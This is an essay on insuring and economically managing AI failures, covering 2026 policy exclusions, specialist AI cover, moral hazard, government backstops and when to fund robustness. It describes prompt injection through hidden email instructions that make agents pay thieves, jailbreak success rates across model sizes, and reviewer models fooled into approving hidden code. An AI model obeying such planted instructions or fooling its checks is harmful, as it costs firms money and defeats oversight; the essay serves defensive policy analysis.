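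Public databases have the same limitation. The research organisation RAND examined 713 generative AI incidents and found that 84% concerned misinformation and deepfakes, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026). Of 249 lawsuits, 60% were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Insurers' own records are short or private. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no published claims record for any of the AI policies. Two of the main sellers had offered such cover for less than two years.

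More years of data would help less than they do with fires, because attackers change their methods once a defence works.

Insurers also worry about many losses occurring at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford one AI provider's mistake causing 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, considers the most extreme accumulations of cyber losses too large for private companies to cover (study described in Hinton (2026), *Swiss Re*). Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity (reported in Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

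### The exclusions of 2026

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, and insurers paid for AI-related losses unless the wording excluded them. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to what happened 20 years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber insurance.

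Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which covers a business when it injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs such as defamation. The main form, CG 40 47, removes cover for such harm "arising out of" generative AI. Verisk said it wanted to let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

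The phrase "arising out of" could be read broadly. If a burglar manipulates the language model in a smart lock and injures the owner, the lock maker's insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, even though a person inflicted it. It is less clear whether Verisk's exclusion applies to evasion attacks on older kinds of AI. Verisk defines generative AI as a trained system able to create "content or responses". A program that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" creates no content, but an insurer might call its label a response.

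Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's exclusion bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation that AI played a part could be enough to lose cover. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. According to Allen, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

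These figures overstate how much cover has disappeared, because an insurer with permission to use an exclusion might choose not to. AIG, for instance, said it had no plans to apply its own. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August, but this isn't the number of customers affected. ISO's wording appears in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND found no data on how many insurers had adopted these particular forms. RAND concluded that most insurers still neither include nor exclude AI.

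More exclusions may follow, since ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting some for AI agents. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

### Policies sold for AI failures

There is now a small market for the AI cover that other insurers are removing from their policies. The table draws on descriptions in Allen, RAND's study, and Leung and colleagues.

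| Policy | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | A model that performs worse than promised | Insurer and customer agree on a measure of performance in advance |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, including data leaks | Up to $50 million per customer, with an audit |
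| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy | Poisoned training data, misuse of others' data, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for firms that develop or deploy their own generative models |
| Coalition's addition to its cyber policy | AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions | Doesn't cover faulty AI outputs in general |

Leung and colleagues found nine products whose sellers publicly claimed to cover evasion attacks and eight whose sellers claimed to cover data poisoning. These counts come mostly from marketing material, so they are an upper limit on how many of the products' contracts would pay for such attacks.

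The limits look adequate for a single firm, since the average loss IBM reports for breaches involving prompt injection, $5.89 million, is well below $25 million. But if one attack caused that loss at 1,000 customers, the insurers would owe almost $6 billion. AXA XL's condition also leaves out the many firms that only use a model through someone else's service, such as ChatGPT. An insurer can inspect a model that its customer controls, but a small business that subscribes to a chatbot can give the insurer little to inspect.

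RAND found no separate AI policy filed in the US "admitted" market, where state regulators oversee policy wording. Several specialist policies are sold outside this market, which can leave customers less protected if the insurer fails.

### Which policy pays for a prompt injection

One trick can cause several kinds of loss, and each points to a different policy. The table applies this to examples from earlier sections.

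| Result of the injection | Most likely policy | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An office assistant sends private files to a stranger | Cyber | Was this "unauthorised access" if the assistant had permission to read the files? |
| An agent pays a thief | Crime | Does cover for a deceived employee extend to deceived software? |
| A software company's agent deletes a client's records | Technology errors and omissions, a form of professional liability | Does the policy cover mistakes by the company's AI? |
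| A medical assistant omits an allergy and a patient is injured | Malpractice for the hospital, general liability for the maker | Has the insurer added an AI exclusion? |

Leung and colleagues expect cyber insurance to remain the main cover for prompt injection, with AI policies paying for what it misses. They note that cyber insurance has expanded to cover new kinds of attack before, including ransomware. Theft through an AI agent seems the most likely gap. Cyber policies often limit or exclude cover for stolen money, and a crime policy may pay only if a person was deceived, so the firm whose agent diverted $180,000 might collect nothing even if it held both.

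Verisk's exclusions matter more when someone is hurt than when a firm's own money is stolen, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover that theft anyway. If a small software maker has no insurance, a patient who wins a claim against it may not be paid.

Insurers have avoided settling who pays. AXA XL named four scenarios, including an AI-related data breach and an outage at a major AI provider, and said that each involves different policies, but did not specify which (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). CyberCube, which models risk for insurers, published a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven kinds of policy, and left all 66 squares blank for each insurer to fill in (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*).

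Allen reproduces a grid, adapted by the Geneva Association from Aon's work, that sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of insurance policy. About 80% of the squares are marked "excluded". This share overstates the gap in cover, because a firm needs only one policy to cover each risk, and some policies would not be expected to cover certain risks, such as property insurance for discrimination. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated, and point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims. Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, reports the insurer's view that confirmed AI claims understate the industry's exposure for the same reason. Customers may therefore have more cover than they realise, but they will find out how much only after a loss.

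### Security as a condition of cover

Insurance can make a firm careless. Suppose the firm in the invoice example can expect to lose $180,000 to a hijacked agent once every three years, or $60,000 a year on average. Having staff check payments to new accounts prevents the loss and costs $14 an hour, or $28,000 a year. The checks are worthwhile if the firm is uninsured, but with full insurance it could save $28,000 a year by dropping them, and the insurer would pay for the thefts. To counter this problem, called moral hazard, the insurer requires the checks or charges much more without them.

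LawAI points out that insurers also gain from reducing risk, because lower risk lets them cut premiums and attract customers. Some already set conditions for AI. Underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern their AI systems, and Munich Re tested a mortgage-screening model before insuring its performance.

AIUC, a San Francisco company that certifies and insures AI agents, has written its own standard, AIUC-1. A company seeking a certificate has its agent tested for problems such as data leaks and unsafe use of tools, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and an auditor then reviews the evidence. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy backed by the standard, which involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks (Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). The variety of the attacks matters more than their number, as in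 other red-team tests.

Zeltser, a security specialist, says AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company under review also chooses its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Insurers normally have a reason to test strictly, because they lose money on claims if they certify weak AI agents. That reason may be weaker for AIUC, which Leung and colleagues describe as a managing general agent, a firm that sells policies on behalf of other insurers. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC has less to lose from a lenient test, unless its contracts make it share the losses.

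### Did security requirements reduce cyber losses?

Supporters of this approach often cite ordinary cyber insurance. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers' questionnaires and discounts raised security standards across industry. Firms plausibly improved their security to qualify for cover, but the argument doesn't establish that their losses fell.

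Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2025. By Allen's account, they found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

Insurers' profits can't settle the dispute, because they also depend on prices. If an insurer pays $70 million in claims on $100 million of premiums, then doubles its prices, claims can fall from 70% of premiums to 35% without preventing any attacks. A better test would compare losses over several years at similar firms, only some of which had to meet a security requirement. Security conditions have not been proven to have reduced cyber losses, so there is little basis for assuming that AIUC-1 will reduce losses from attacks on AI.

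Allen sees the record of cyber insurance as a reason to collect better data on AI from the start, and Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standard reports of AI incidents. Allen proposes an anonymous database based on the one American pilots use to report near misses. He argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws, because a report that a model approved a fraudulent invoice doesn't help attackers. That is true of ordinary mistakes, but if the invoice contained a hidden instruction, a detailed report would show others how to repeat the attack, possibly on several companies' models. The database would therefore have to withhold the wording of successful attacks until developers had repaired their models.

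### Should governments cover the largest losses?

Governments have stepped in before when insurers wouldn't cover a disaster. The United States has backed insurance for nuclear accidents since 1957 and for terrorism since 2002, and Britain set up a terrorism scheme in 1993 after IRA bombings in London. Allen proposes a similar American backstop for AI, with the government paying for certified catastrophes once the industry's losses passed a set amount. Insurers could then sell more cover, because they would no longer need to hold enough money for the worst year.

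FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that cyber insurers can't spread their risk the way home insurers can. A home insurer can sell policies in both Ohio and Florida, knowing that one hurricane won't hit all its customers, but a cyberattack can hit firms in any place or industry.

The main objection to having the government cover large losses is again moral hazard. In the earlier example of hospitals that share a model, an attack would cost $1 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. If insurers could halve that chance by spending $3 million a year on security, the average annual loss would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so the spending would be worthwhile. But if the government pays everything above $200 million, the insurers' own average loss falls only from $2 million to $1 million, and they have no financial reason to spend the $3 million.

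Making insurers pay part of the loss above the threshold helps, but perhaps not enough. Under the American terrorism scheme, they pay 20% of it. On those terms, the security would save the hospitals' insurers $1.8 million a year, which is still less than it costs. The government could instead charge insurers for its guarantee according to risk. If it charged $8 million a year, and $4 million once the security was in place, the insurers would save $5 million a year in total and buy the security. But to set that charge, the government would need the data that insurers lack.

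A government backstop would affect how much insurers and their customers spent on security from the day it began, even if no catastrophe ever triggered it. Allen argues that it would cost nothing in that case, which is true of payouts. Leung and colleagues rate a backstop as having the highest moral hazard of the six options they compare. They expect it to be adopted last, because no AI disaster has yet created the political pressure for one.

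A certified catastrophe would also be hard to define. The nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors at known sites, as Allen notes, whereas firms have built AI models into millions of business processes. Catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer out of investors' money after a specified event, have a similar problem. A bond designed to pay out when a model goes offline for a day wouldn't be triggered by an attack that left the model running but giving false answers.

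The model developer's incentives may matter most, since hospitals and their insurers can't repair the model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so an insurer that compensates a hospital may recover little from OpenAI. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that leading AI companies jointly own an insurer, enforce standards on one another and review each other's incidents. Dattani co-founded AIUC, which also supports the idea in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. As co-owners, developers would lose money when a competitor's model failed, so they would have a reason to demand better security from each other. But the insurer would have only a few members, and a single attack that worked on several of their models could exhaust its funds.

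## Whether growing dependence makes robustness work more urgent

Even with liability law and insurance, people who can't repair the model bear much of the cost of attacks. Developers and governments therefore have to decide how much to spend on robustness and whether to spend it now or wait until the losses are larger. Spending early makes sense if defences take a long time to develop or weak systems will be hard to replace, while waiting is better if research will be cheaper later or simpler precautions are enough.

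### The argument that money will follow the losses

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains why defence might catch up later. Few people were then losing large sums to attacks on AI. FAR.AI argues that once much of the world economy depends on vulnerable AI, robustness research could attract as much money as all information security does, or even as much as a country's defence budget. Advanced AI could also make the research cheaper by doing some of it.

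The essay's odds on when researchers will solve the problem are its authors' personal estimates from March 2023. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

| When researchers solve adversarial robustness | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

FAR.AI counts robustness as solved once attackers can't in practice exploit a system's vulnerabilities to cause a catastrophe. A system that attackers could always trick into giving them 10% more in a trade would still qualify. Losses like those from the Chinese tax fraud and the hijacked agent that diverted $180,000 could therefore still occur after robustness was solved, so we can infer little about ordinary losses even from the 65% chance of an eventual solution.

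FAR.AI wanted the robustness problem solved early but knew of few promising approaches that others were neglecting. It rated robustness research as not neglected because many people had worked on it, with modest results. But it added that most of this work concerned tiny changes to images, and that few people had studied highly capable systems under realistic threat models. A funder could therefore still find important gaps in a crowded field.

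Events since 2023 partly support the prediction about money. Developers' test results show that they have made their models harder to hijack by prompt injection, although no large loss from such an attack is publicly known. They had a commercial reason, because customers may not buy an agent that strangers can control.

The history of ordinary computing is less encouraging. Many organisations still run old, insecure systems despite the huge cost of cybercrime. A 2025 review of digital government, cited by the UK Parliament's research office, POST, found that funding decisions typically favoured programmes with short-term, predictable returns, often at the expense of resilience and security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)). Large losses do lead to spending, but not always on the weaknesses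 that cause them.

FAR.AI also compares robustness to cryptography. Codebreakers defeated most ciphers for centuries, and by 1999 they had broken DES, a standard from 1975. Its successor, AES, adopted in 2001, has withstood attack since. Defenders can therefore win for good if a solution exists that is hard to find but even harder to break. But cryptographers can state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, such as read a message without the key. Nobody has an equally exact rule for which sentences in an email an AI agent should obey, so more money may not produce a similar result.

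### AI systems that train and check other AI systems

FAR.AI worried most about "helper" systems, which developers use to train or check other AI systems. For example, a helper may score a model's answers during training, and the training adjusts the model to raise those scores. If the helper scores some bad answers too highly, training will make the model more likely to give them, even though nobody is attempting an attack.

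The essay draws on experiments with KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person. Researchers trained a second program to exploit its weaknesses, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The second program beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. A later attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. FAR.AI concedes that Go may not be typical, but the result shows that a system can be far better than people at a task and still lose to an attacker trained with much less computing.

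A helper that only checks the finished model is safer, because training doesn't reward the model for fooling it. But if an expensive model fails the check, developers will probably adjust it and try again rather than abandon it. If the helper wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models, and each attempt is independent, an unsafe model has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Growing dependence on AI makes adversarial vulnerabilities a worse problem. A firm whose agents write more code than its staff can read will probably ask another model to review it, and an attacker could hide text in the code that causes the reviewing model to approve it. Limiting the first agent's access to money or email wouldn't prevent this. Either the reviewing model has to resist the attack, or the firm needs a process that still works when the reviewing model is wrong. FAR.AI prefers the second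 approach, which it calls fault-tolerant alignment and considers highly neglected, though it says the idea needs more work.

### What would have stopped eight known attacks

Raff and colleagues argue for cheaper measures. Their break-even model led them to advise most companies against training robust models. They also reviewed eight supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE's catalogue, and asked what would have stopped each one.

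| Case | What happened | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers copied text from the product's list of trusted programs into malicious files | A robust model |
| Face recognition leak | A badly configured server exposed a company's training data and code | Basic security, then a robust model |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy of the filter and used it to design emails that got through | Nothing more, as other parts of the filter still worked |
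| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by sending it many sentences | Nothing, as copying every language pair would take over 5,000 such attacks |
| Search results | Google presented evidence that Bing was copying its results | Nothing |
| Chinese tax fraud | Criminals passed a face check with animated photographs | Fingerprints, or a cryptographic key issued in person |
| Patterned hat | Researchers prevented face recognition | A guard, or software that crops out the hat |
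| Voice check | Researchers played a sound while an impostor spoke | Accepting calls only from registered telephones |

A robust model was part of the remedy in only two of the eight cases in the public catalogue, and in one of those it was needed only because of a basic security failure. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust models are most useful when attackers have already stolen a company's data, or when a product runs on customers' computers, where anyone can take it apart. The catalogue is weak evidence about how often attacks happen, because firms may not notice or report them. It is better evidence about remedies, because each case shows how an attack worked.

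Raff and colleagues recommend random audits, signed training data and restricted access, for example by requiring a credit card before anyone can query the model. If someone tampers with signed data, a firm can return to the last good copy. The firm can also look for odd behaviour, such as a translation customer in France who asks for many languages but never French.

The advice applies only for now, because Raff and colleagues expect attacks on AI to become the easiest option for criminals once firms have closed the other routes. They therefore want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. They think governments, banks and commercially successful model suppliers should start sooner because these organizations face stronger attackers or larger losses.

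### Which cheaper measures still work for agents

Access limits are much less useful when the model is an agent. Raff and colleagues considered an attacker who queries the model directly, but someone can attack an agent without logging in by hiding an instruction in an email it reads. Verifying every user's identity would not prevent this, so a firm has to limit what the agent can read and do instead.

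Audits still show how often attacks succeed, but they may come too late. A weekly audit would find the $180,000 of diverted payments after the thief had moved the money, so irreversible actions have to be checked before they are carried out. Signatures still protect training data from later tampering, but a signature on an incoming email proves only which account sent it, and a criminal who has taken over a supplier's account can send signed email too.

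Raff and colleagues also suggest retraining a model regularly so that old attacks stop working. That seems less reliable for language models. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks that worked on the strongest model often worked on other companies' models too, so they might well still work after a routine update.

Filters are another defense that is easy to add. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested open models with and without filters and had people judge the answers. The filters helped against simple attacks but less against long, complex jailbreaks, and the paper concludes that they aren't enough by themselves.

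The main advice has held up better than some of the individual measures. Most firms should still change the system around the model instead of training a robust one, especially since many now rent models they can't retrain. But the exceptions have become more important. A developer whose model serves thousands of firms is the kind of supplier that Raff and colleagues wanted to start robustness work early. Attackers also have full access to open-weight models, whereas they once had to steal a model to get that access.

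### How much a firm should spend on security

A well-known result in the economics of security limits what a firm should spend in its own interest. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains the model behind it, by Gordon and Loeb. A firm has a probability v of suffering a breach that would cost it L, so its expected loss is vL. If it spends z on security, the probability falls to S(z, v). The firm should choose z to maximise

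[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The first part is the loss it avoids and the second is what it pays. It should keep spending until one more euro would reduce the expected loss by one euro. Gordon and Loeb assume that each euro helps less than the one before and that no amount removes the risk completely. For two broad classes of S, they proved that the best z is never more than vL/e (where e is about 2.718), or about 37% of the expected loss. Mathematicians later extended the result to many other cases, and other researchers found exceptions.

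With an expected loss of €1 million, the ceiling is €0.37 million. The best amount may be much lower, depending on how well security spending works. Suppose every h euros of spending halves the remaining risk. The best amount is then

z = h × log₂(0.693 × vL / h)

or nothing, if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows the result for a firm that expects to lose €1 million, and for society if the same attack would cost everyone together, including the firm, €5 million.

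| Cost of halving the risk (h) | Best for the firm | Best for society |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | €61,000 | €84,000 |
| €100,000 | €279,000 | €512,000 |
| €250,000 | €368,000 | €948,000 |
| €500,000 | €236,000 | €1.40 million |
| €1 million | Nothing | €1.79 million |

A firm spends little on security when it is very cheap, because a small amount removes most of the risk, and when it is very expensive, because accepting the loss is the better choice. Spending peaks between these extremes, at about 37% of the firm's expected loss.

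The right-hand column shows what goes wrong when a firm ignores losses to other people. With five times as much at stake, society's ceiling is €1.84 million. The gap is small if halving the risk costs €10,000, but if it costs €1 million, the firm spends nothing when €1.79 million would be worthwhile. Robust AI may well be closer to the expensive end, given how many published defences have failed. If so, firms that use AI will underinvest most in the protection that is hardest to build.

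The same formula shows how spending should change as dependence grows. Suppose the firm's own expected loss rises tenfold, to €10 million. If it costs €100,000 each time the risk is halved, the firm's best spending only about doubles, from €279,000 to €612,000. If each halving costs €1 million, its best spending rises from nothing to €2.8 million. So a firm that was right to spend nothing on an expensive defence may later need to spend a lot on it.

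These calculations assume that spending reliably reduces risk. But adaptive attacks beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, so a firm that paid for one of these might get very little protection against a skilled attacker. The model also treats security as a single decision, so it can't show what a firm loses by starting late.

### Why old systems stay in use

Delaying a defence does the most harm when vulnerable systems are hard to replace. Suppose a company sells 100,000 AI-controlled locks a year, each lock lasts ten years, and the company can't update them. If it develops a defence after two years, 200,000 vulnerable locks will be in use, the last of them until year 12. If it takes eight years, there will be 800,000, the last of them in use until year 18.

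Cultural barriers, skills gaps, high costs and divided responsibilities have also made it difficult for public bodies to replace old software, according to the National Audit Office, cited by POST. The NCSC expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

This argument is weaker for models that run on a supplier's servers, where one repair can protect every customer, as with EchoLeak. It is stronger for cars, medical devices and for copies of open-weight models, which the developer can't recall. It also applies to the way people work, because a firm that has dismissed the staff who used to check invoices can't get their experience back with a software update.

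### Whether larger models resist attacks better

If robustness improved automatically as models grew, delaying work on it would do little harm. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Most of the tasks were to sort text into categories, and the attacks added a short string to each input.

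Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged film reviews, an attack fooled the smallest one almost every time and a model with 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. When they looked for spam, one model was easier to fool than another more than 50 times smaller. When they compared the lengths of words, size made no difference.

Training on examples of attacks helped models of every size tested. On several tasks, it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. But when attacker and defender both doubled their computing, the attacker gained. This advantage shrank as models got larger, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model they trained this way had about 12 billion parameters. Models trained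 to resist attack text at the end of an input also didn't reliably resist it at the beginning.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computing an attacker needs. The table shows the average number of arithmetic operations, in trillions, at which half of the harmful requests succeeded against two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Jailbreak method | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
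|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a string of text that breaks the model | 20 | 400 | 20 times |
| Having another model rewrite the request | 16 | 39 | 2.5 times |
| Trying ready-made templates | 8 | 23 | 2.8 times |

The twentyfold increase overstates the benefit of size. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of that attack takes about 14 times as much compute, but the attacker needs only about 1.4 times as many steps. An attacker can also avoid the increase by using a template. Even the most compute-intensive method took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request.

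Further training doesn't always help either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested another model, Tulu 3, after each of three training stages. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after training on examples of good answers, 67% after training on people's preferences, and 90% after a last stage that rewarded correct answers. Developers normally release the last version, which was the easiest of the three to jailbreak. Safety training on another model, Qwen3-4B, lowered the success rate of rewritten requests from 98% to 75% but raised that of calculated strings from 36% to 67%.

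The pattern is similar among the largest models. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found no significant relationship between size and resistance to jailbreaks across ten models from eight companies, though a sample of ten could easily miss a moderate one. Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, two kinds of automated attack succeeded on 5.76% of harmful requests to Opus 4.8 and 2.72% to Fable 5, but 8.19% to the newer Fable 5.1. Developers can make progress against a specific attack by working on it, as Anthropic has with prompt injection, but these studies give little reason to expect models to be more robust just because they are larger or newer.

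### Whether attacks are getting cheaper

Attacks on ordinary computer systems have quickly become easier to carry out. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) described a marked rise in attacks since September.

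Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that attackers are using AI agents that work faster than people, search more thoroughly and learn immediately from failure. They run these agents on cheap open models or illegally resold access. An agent can now find in minutes a forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years. The agents are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

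These attackers use AI against ordinary systems, so the rise is not in attacks on AI models. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness and believes standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. This supports Raff and colleagues' view that most organisations should deal with basic security first.

The same could happen to AI systems. The attackers' programs began as red-teaming tools, and AI developers use similar programs to search for jailbreaks and injections. If those spread in the same way, a firm could no longer assume that attackers will only copy a few well-known phrases, as most now do. Standard practice would also help less, because a firm can patch a known software flaw but nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection.

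Criminals can save more by building an attack on an open model and then trying it on a closed one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this, 15% of the attacks succeeded. But lower costs don't create a motive. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but won't change their goals. Cheaper attacks should therefore do the most harm where attackers already have something to gain, as in payment fraud.

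### Which measure should come first

For most firms that use agents, safer system design should come first, because it works now, while robustness is still unsolved. In the invoice example, hijackings cost the firm an average of $60,000 a year. A model that is half as easy to hijack would save it $30,000. Having staff check payments to new accounts costs $28,000 and prevents almost the whole loss, for a net saving of about $32,000.

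The checks and a more robust model partly replace each other. Once the checks are in place, a more robust model saves the firm almost nothing on this risk. But if that model prevented more than 53% of hijackings, the remaining loss would fall below $28,000 a year, and the checks would no longer be worth their cost.

If 1,000 firms using the same model face this risk and none checks payments, halving hijackings would save them $30 million a year in total. Spending several million dollars on robustness would then be worthwhile for society, but the model's developer has a reason to do it only if customers pay more for a safer model or the law makes the developer share their losses.

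Making models robust takes priority where there is no separate action to block. A malware detector produces only a verdict, and having a person check every file would defeat its purpose. The same is true when one AI system checks another, and when a jailbroken model's answer is harmful in itself. In these cases the need for robustness grows directly with dependence, because people can't check more as the work increases.

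Fallbacks should come first for services that can't stop, such as hospitals, especially if many of them share a model. A hospital that keeps its doctors practised at working without AI can also cope with an accident or a supplier's withdrawal, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. But it has to start this before it depends fully on AI, because retraining doctors after an attack would take far longer than the emergency allows. Even then, a fallback helps against an attack only if someone notices it.

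Slower adoption has the greatest downside of the options, because people go without the benefits of AI while they wait. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends mainly on whether the system can be repaired after deployment. Suppose a device lasts ten years, brings in €2 million a year and loses €0.5 million of that to attacks. A better defence may be ready next year and would cut the annual loss to €0.1 million.

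| Choice | Net benefit over ten years if the defence arrives next year |
|---|---|
| Buy now, and update the device next year | €18.6 million |
| Wait a year, then buy | €17.1 million |
| Buy now a device that can't be updated | €15 million |

If the device can be updated, the buyer should not wait. If it can't, waiting a year gains €2.1 million, provided the defence arrives on time. If the defence is late, the buyer earns only €13.5 million. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the defence has more than about a 42% chance of arriving within the year. A buyer might reasonably expect those odds for a narrow repair to a known flaw, but research so far gives no basis for expecting them for a general solution to adversarial robustness, so a buyer hoping for one would do better to insist on a device that the maker can update.
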